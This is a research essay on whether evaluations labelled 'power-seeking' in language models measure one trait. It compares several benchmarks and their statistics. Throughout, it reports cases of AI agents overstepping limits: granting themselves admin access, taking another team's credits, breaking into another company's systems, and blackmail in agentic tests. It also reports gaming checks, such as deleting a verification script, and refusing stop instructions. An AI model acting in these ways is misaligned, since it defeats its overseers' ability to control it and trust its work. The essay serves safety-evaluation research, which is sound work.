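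## Power-seeking as a label in language model evaluations

Researchers took "agreeableness" from human psychology, but "power-seeking" comes from a theory about AI. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some things are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to pursue them. For example, a system cannot finish its work if someone switches it off, and money and computing power help with most tasks. Researchers can use the thesis to list behaviours to look for, such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, but not to decide how to combine them into one score. Research teams have used the label "power-seeking" for the results of very different tests.

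### What each test counts

An early approach was to measure models' stated preferences. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had language models write multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as wanting influence, and scored a model by how often it picked the answer that matched the behaviour. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about storing information in a model's weights, uses a version in which the model answers in its own words and a judge model rates the answer from 1 (clearly rejects power) to 4 (clearly willing to gain, keep or use it). The judge is also instructed to look for answers that acknowledge the value of having power, which a sensible opinion about politics might do.

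These tests measure what a model says about itself, and self-reports of other traits have often failed to match what models do. The format of a question can also change the answer. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026), models advised a household on whether to support a tax to improve water quality. In a yes-or-no vote, Claude Haiku 4.5 always supported a tax of $3,000 a year. When it was asked for the most the household should pay, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household in that question was richer. Similarly, a model might say yes to having more influence but not mention influence when asked what it wants.

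The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) scores choices in text-based adventure games. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark's concept of power as the ability to influence the state of the world. The power score adds up physical energy, money, effects on others' well-being and effects on social status, and averages the total over several playthroughs. Some of the underlying labels are odd, such as one cited in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), an evaluation of an automated misbehaviour detector, that rates taking a nap as more power-seeking than pretending to be a rich guest.

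Agentic tests give a model a job and the tools to do it. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) defines power-seeking as trying to gain resources, escape oversight or avoid being shut down when the assigned work does not require it. It cites the MACHIAVELLI paper for this definition, but MACHIAVELLI's power score also includes influence that a player needs to finish the game.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave models workplace tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking cloud-computing credits from another team. They call the shortcuts "instrumentally convergent behaviour" and note that other researchers often group such behaviours under "power-seeking". They also count shortcuts in two conditions where the rules allow them. The differences they report between conditions imply that about 18 of their 86 cases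 were permitted shortcuts.

Applying the definitions to the same four acts shows how far apart they are:

| Act | Questions about influence | MACHIAVELLI | SysAdmin | Instrumental Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it would welcome more influence but takes none | Counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Earns money that it needs to complete its task | Does not count | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
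| Gives itself lasting administrator access after finishing a job | Does not count | No clear rule | Counts | Counts only if this is the task's shortcut |
| Takes another team's credits without approval to finish a job | Does not count | Counts as a gain in money | Counts if an approved way was available | Counts |

A reviewer who pools these scores because all four tests concern power-seeking assumes that their different definitions of it do not matter. That might be true if the same models score high on every test, but the reviewer would have to check whether they do.

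### SysAdmin and its corrected rates

Azarm and colleagues put seven models in charge of a Linux system in an isolated environment. In one task, the model had to create a user account that could read log files but not change them. A model that also gave itself unrestricted administrator rights would count as power-seeking. Each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous conversation, and each model completed ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

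Depending on the condition, the instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each model's commands and stated reasoning and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, a raw rate of 1.82%. Each condition had 700 tasks. The judge flagged 14 (2.00%) with neither the threat nor the warning, 7 (1.00%) with the threat alone, 15 (2.14%) with the warning alone, and 15 (2.14%) with both. These small counts provide no evidence that the threat made models more power-seeking.

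Two human annotators then reviewed all 51 flagged tasks and agreed that 40 involved power-seeking. To correct for the judge's errors, the team used its specificity (the share of harmless tasks that it left unflagged) and its sensitivity (the share of real cases that it caught):

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Specificity was 2,749 out of 2,760, or 0.996, and the team assumed a sensitivity of 1. The corrected rate is therefore 1.43%, or 40 out of 2,800. The team's corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

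The overall correction handles false alarms well, because people checked every flagged task, but it is less convincing about missed cases. The annotators read 51 randomly chosen unflagged tasks, then some more, and found no power-seeking. The team assumed that there was none in any of the 2,749 unflagged tasks. Finding no missed cases in 51 tasks is compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%, which would mean up to about 157 more cases and a true rate of around 7%. The additional tasks they read lower that limit, but do not show that the judge caught every case.

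The correction also assumes that the judge had the same false-alarm rate for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest power-seeking score, but this may partly reflect confusion about its task. It could see the names of later tasks in its instructions, and it sometimes started them before being asked and made up the requirements. Once, after repairing some scripts, it analysed log files without being asked. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its flagged behaviour to hallucination and say that its score would have been lower if they had separated hallucination from power-seeking.

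As a positive control, the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and human evaluators agreed. This shows that the judge can recognise blatant power-seeking, but it is weak evidence that the judge would detect subtle cases nobody had requested. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own runs, so a different judge would have made the control stronger.

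### Why low rates are hard to correlate

Rates near zero create a floor effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 24 of the 51 flagged tasks, while the other six models each had 0 to 8 flagged tasks out of 400. Differences as large as those among the six would arise fairly often even if they all had the same underlying rate (p of about 0.14, treating the tasks as independent). If researchers compared these seven models' SysAdmin scores with their scores on another test, the correlation would depend mostly on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

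Even real differences between models would be hard to detect. Suppose models' true rates average 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With 400 tasks per model, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives the scores a repeatability of about 0.42. Two tests with that repeatability would have an expected correlation of only 0.42 even if they measured the same trait.

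A low rate can also reflect a lack of persistence, because a model that gives up early has fewer opportunities to overstep, much as a less active fish has fewer opportunities to look bold. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns and completed no more than 43% of its tasks in any condition. Across all seven models, the judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer.

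### Do tests of power-seeking agree?

No published study appears to have run two or more tests of power-seeking on the same models and correlated the results. *Just Ask Jev* comes close, because it uses the benchmarks MACHIAVELLI and InstrumentalEval under the heading "power seeking". But it applies them to a single model, Llama 3.2 3B, so it cannot show whether models that score high on one also score high on the other. It also gives an example of inconsistent labels in InstrumentalEval. Two responses to the same scenario both delayed a shutdown to finish outstanding tasks, but the benchmark counted only one as instrumentally convergent. Inconsistent labels would weaken correlations with other tests.

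The two agentic studies have only one model in common, Claude Opus 4.6. It had a corrected rate of 1.03% in SysAdmin and took no shortcuts in 168 trials of Instrumental Choices. These results do not conflict, because zero shortcuts in 168 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. But one shared model is not enough to tell whether the tests rank models in the same order, so a jingle fallacy is possible but unproven.

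The missing comparison might resemble one already made for persuasion. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. The tests included convincing another model of a false claim, rewriting a text to make it more persuasive and talking a simulated person into eating less meat. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rank correlation was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

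Dementaviciute and colleagues think random variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Part of it came from refusals, which they scored as zero, the same as failed attempts. With this scoring, agreement fell by about a quarter because some models refused the manipulative tasks but not the others. The researchers also cite a 2026 study by Zaman and colleagues, in which six models' rankings in different tests of manipulation had an average correlation of only 0.055.

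Tests of power-seeking could give conflicting results for a similar reason, since a model may score low on one test because it lacks the ability and on another because it declines to act. But the persuasion result can't be used to predict how strongly tests of power-seeking would correlate, because persuasion is partly a skill that developers may want, while power-seeking is a tendency they want to avoid.

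*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) also reports mixed results, from a comparison of agent-safety benchmarks on about 20 models. After adjustment for general capability, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Their correlation with a measure of misaligned behaviour was only 0.13. With so few models, the second correlation could be considerably higher or lower, but the results suggest that one "safety" score should not be used to represent both jailbreak resistance and misaligned behaviour.

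### Is power-seeking just another name for its neighbours?

Self-preservation and resource acquisition are usually components of power-seeking. The SysAdmin score combines them with three other categories: increasing autonomy, modifying the environment and concealing actions. Reporting a component separately is reasonable because a model might resist shutdown without acquiring resources. A reviewer commits a jangle fallacy if she treats one team's "shutdown resistance" and another's "power-seeking" as separate findings when both teams counted the same behaviour.

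Even the component labels can depend on context. When Claude Opus 4.6 faced the termination threat, it sometimes went back to failed tasks to raise its pass rate above 70%, and the judge counted this as self-preservation. Without the threat, the same repairs might have looked like diligence. The model's output mentioned the threshold, which supports the judge's label, but reaching it was also part of doing the job well.

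Scheming usually means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of a system's developers or users. Azarm and colleagues distinguish it from power-seeking because scheming involves intentional deception, while a model can seek power openly. The scores can still overlap because strategic concealment is one of SysAdmin's categories of power-seeking. A model that hid its actions to gain more access could count as both.

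Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It doesn't have to involve gaining lasting influence. For example, after struggling to configure a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that checked its work. The judge counted this as specification gaming, but deleting the script could also count as evading oversight, which is part of the team's definition of power-seeking.

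In SysAdmin, the judge must assign each behaviour to only one category. This rule prevents double counting, but it may also make the categories look more distinct than they are. Across the seven models, the published scores for power-seeking and specification gaming have a rank correlation of about 0.04. This is weak evidence that the two scores measure separate traits, both because of the rule and because, with only seven models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.77.

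The choice of category can change which model looks most power-seeking. During some tasks, the team sent the model a security alert with an instruction to stop work and a code that matched one in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. The team recorded these refusals separately as "resistance to goal modification", although its list of common signs of power-seeking includes resisting shutdown or oversight. If the refusals had counted as power-seeking, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is a reasonable argument for leaving them out, because Claude Opus 4.6 said it suspected a social engineering attack, and refusing a suspicious order can be good security practice.

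Similar behaviours appear in tests with other names. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), PropensityBench counts how often an agent under pressure uses a forbidden tool when a safe one would work equally well, and a test of "agentic misalignment" counts blackmail, leaks and failures to prevent a death. A forbidden tool might give the agent more power, help it finish sooner or both, so readers cannot tell from the test's name which trait it measures.

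A single real incident can also fit several labels. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That motive suggests reward hacking, but the agents also gained access without permission, which many definitions would count as power-seeking, so the same incident could be listed under both labels.

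### What reviews of benchmarks have found

These problems are common in tests of language models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, especially for alignment benchmarks. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what was intended, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that were reviewed twice (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

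Bean and colleagues recommend defining the phenomenon precisely, measuring its components separately and checking whether unrelated skills affect the score. For power-seeking, that would mean reporting resource acquisition separately from resistance to shutdown, and checking whether models score low only because they cannot do the tasks.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks by running them on 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models in different orders. Sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as well as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the team distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a judge model and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted greater similarity. This is shared method variance,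 as in Anderson's activity wheel, so two power-seeking tests might agree mainly because both use a judge model.

Desai and colleagues included the model-written questions about advanced AI risks but excluded multi-turn tasks, so they could not compare these questions with agentic tests. They grouped the questions with a sycophancy test and a test of knowledge about dangerous weapons under the label "unsafe behaviour". The three tests measure statements about wanting power, agreement with users and factual knowledge, so there is little reason to expect their scores to correlate. Desai and colleagues also point out that weak correlations may mean that a safety concept has several dimensions, rather than that its benchmarks are badly made.

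General capability can also produce misleading correlations. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that benchmarks of how well models match human preferences correlate strongly with general capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found a related problem: the usual factor models infer hidden capabilities from benchmark scores but leave out model size, so the main factor is often little more than a proxy for size. Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size influences the hidden capabilities and these influence the scores, with allowance for measurement error.

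Kearns reports that, after accounting for complexity, this model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than models based only on scaling laws. But he studied what models can do, not what they tend to do. A similar approach could help separate power-seeking from capability, but it would need repeatable scores, and low rates make those difficult to obtain.

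### A study that could test the label

A multitrait-multimethod study could measure power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy, each with questions, text games and agentic tasks. The researchers would first need one definition of each trait. They could define power-seeking as gaining resources, access or freedom from oversight beyond what a task requires. They would then ask the model whether it would keep access it no longer needed, count only unnecessary gains in the games, and record what the model took in the agentic tasks.

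The study would produce nine scores for each model and 36 correlations between pairs of scores. Nine correlations would be between scores for the same trait measured by different methods, nine between scores for different traits measured by the same method, and 18 between scores that differ in both trait and method. If the label is sound, the three power-seeking scores should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores for reward hacking or sycophancy, as Campbell and Fiske require.

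The agentic tasks would have to elicit the target behavior more often than SysAdmin did. One way is to block the official route, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did. Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 trials in the baseline condition and in 37 when the official route was blocked. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

However, a test that blocks the official route may measure determination to finish the job more than power-seeking. Models acting as coders reviewed all 86 cases and judged that 83 were shortcuts towards the assigned task, and that the agent had tried the official route first in 74 of them. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 17 of 210 trials if it was useful and in about 1 of 210 if it was not. This comparison works like the empty compartment in the stickleback study. It suggests that usefulness matters, but it does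 not show what the model would do with power that had no immediate use. A further condition could offer access that would not help with the current task but would help with later ones. Taking that access would be better evidence of power-seeking than taking a shortcut to finish a job.

The researchers would also need to repeat every test, measure general capability separately and avoid using the same judge for every method. They should report refusals on their own, so a model that refuses to play a game does not get the same score as one that plays without seeking power.

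The small number of models would still be a problem. With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.69, so the tests could be almost unrelated or agree strongly. With 53 models, as in Desai and colleagues' study, the interval would be about 0.15 to 0.61. But those models came from 31 families, and counting only the families as independent would widen it to about 0.05 to 0.66. Running more tasks would make each model's score more reliable but would not add independent models. Experiments that change the situation for the same model may therefore give useful answers sooner, although they cannot show whether the tests rank models in the same order.

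### Does the label matter if the act is dangerous?

A developer might reply that an agent that disables its own monitoring has to be prevented from doing so again, whether it is power-seeking, gaming a test or confused. This is a good reason to record dangerous acts even when nobody knows what trait they reflect. A failure to validate "power-seeking" would not make the 40 confirmed cases in SysAdmin harmless.

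Some safeguards work without anyone having to decide whether a model is seeking power. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested two Gemini models on three tasks with the official route blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials. The rate fell to 4 of 18 when the instructions included a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules. Giving the models an approved way to report obstacles had the same effect.

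The label matters when someone uses the score to predict behaviour in a different setting. A company might read that a model has a power-seeking rate of 1% in Linux administration and conclude that it is safe to let the model manage money. That inference assumes the model has a tendency that appears in both settings, which existing tests have not shown. Even the effect of the reminder differed between the two Gemini models. Shortcuts fell from 7 of 9 trials to none in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 6 of 9 to 4 of 9 in Gemini 3 Flash. With nine trials each, the difference could be partly due to chance, but a developer would still need to test the safeguard on each model and task.
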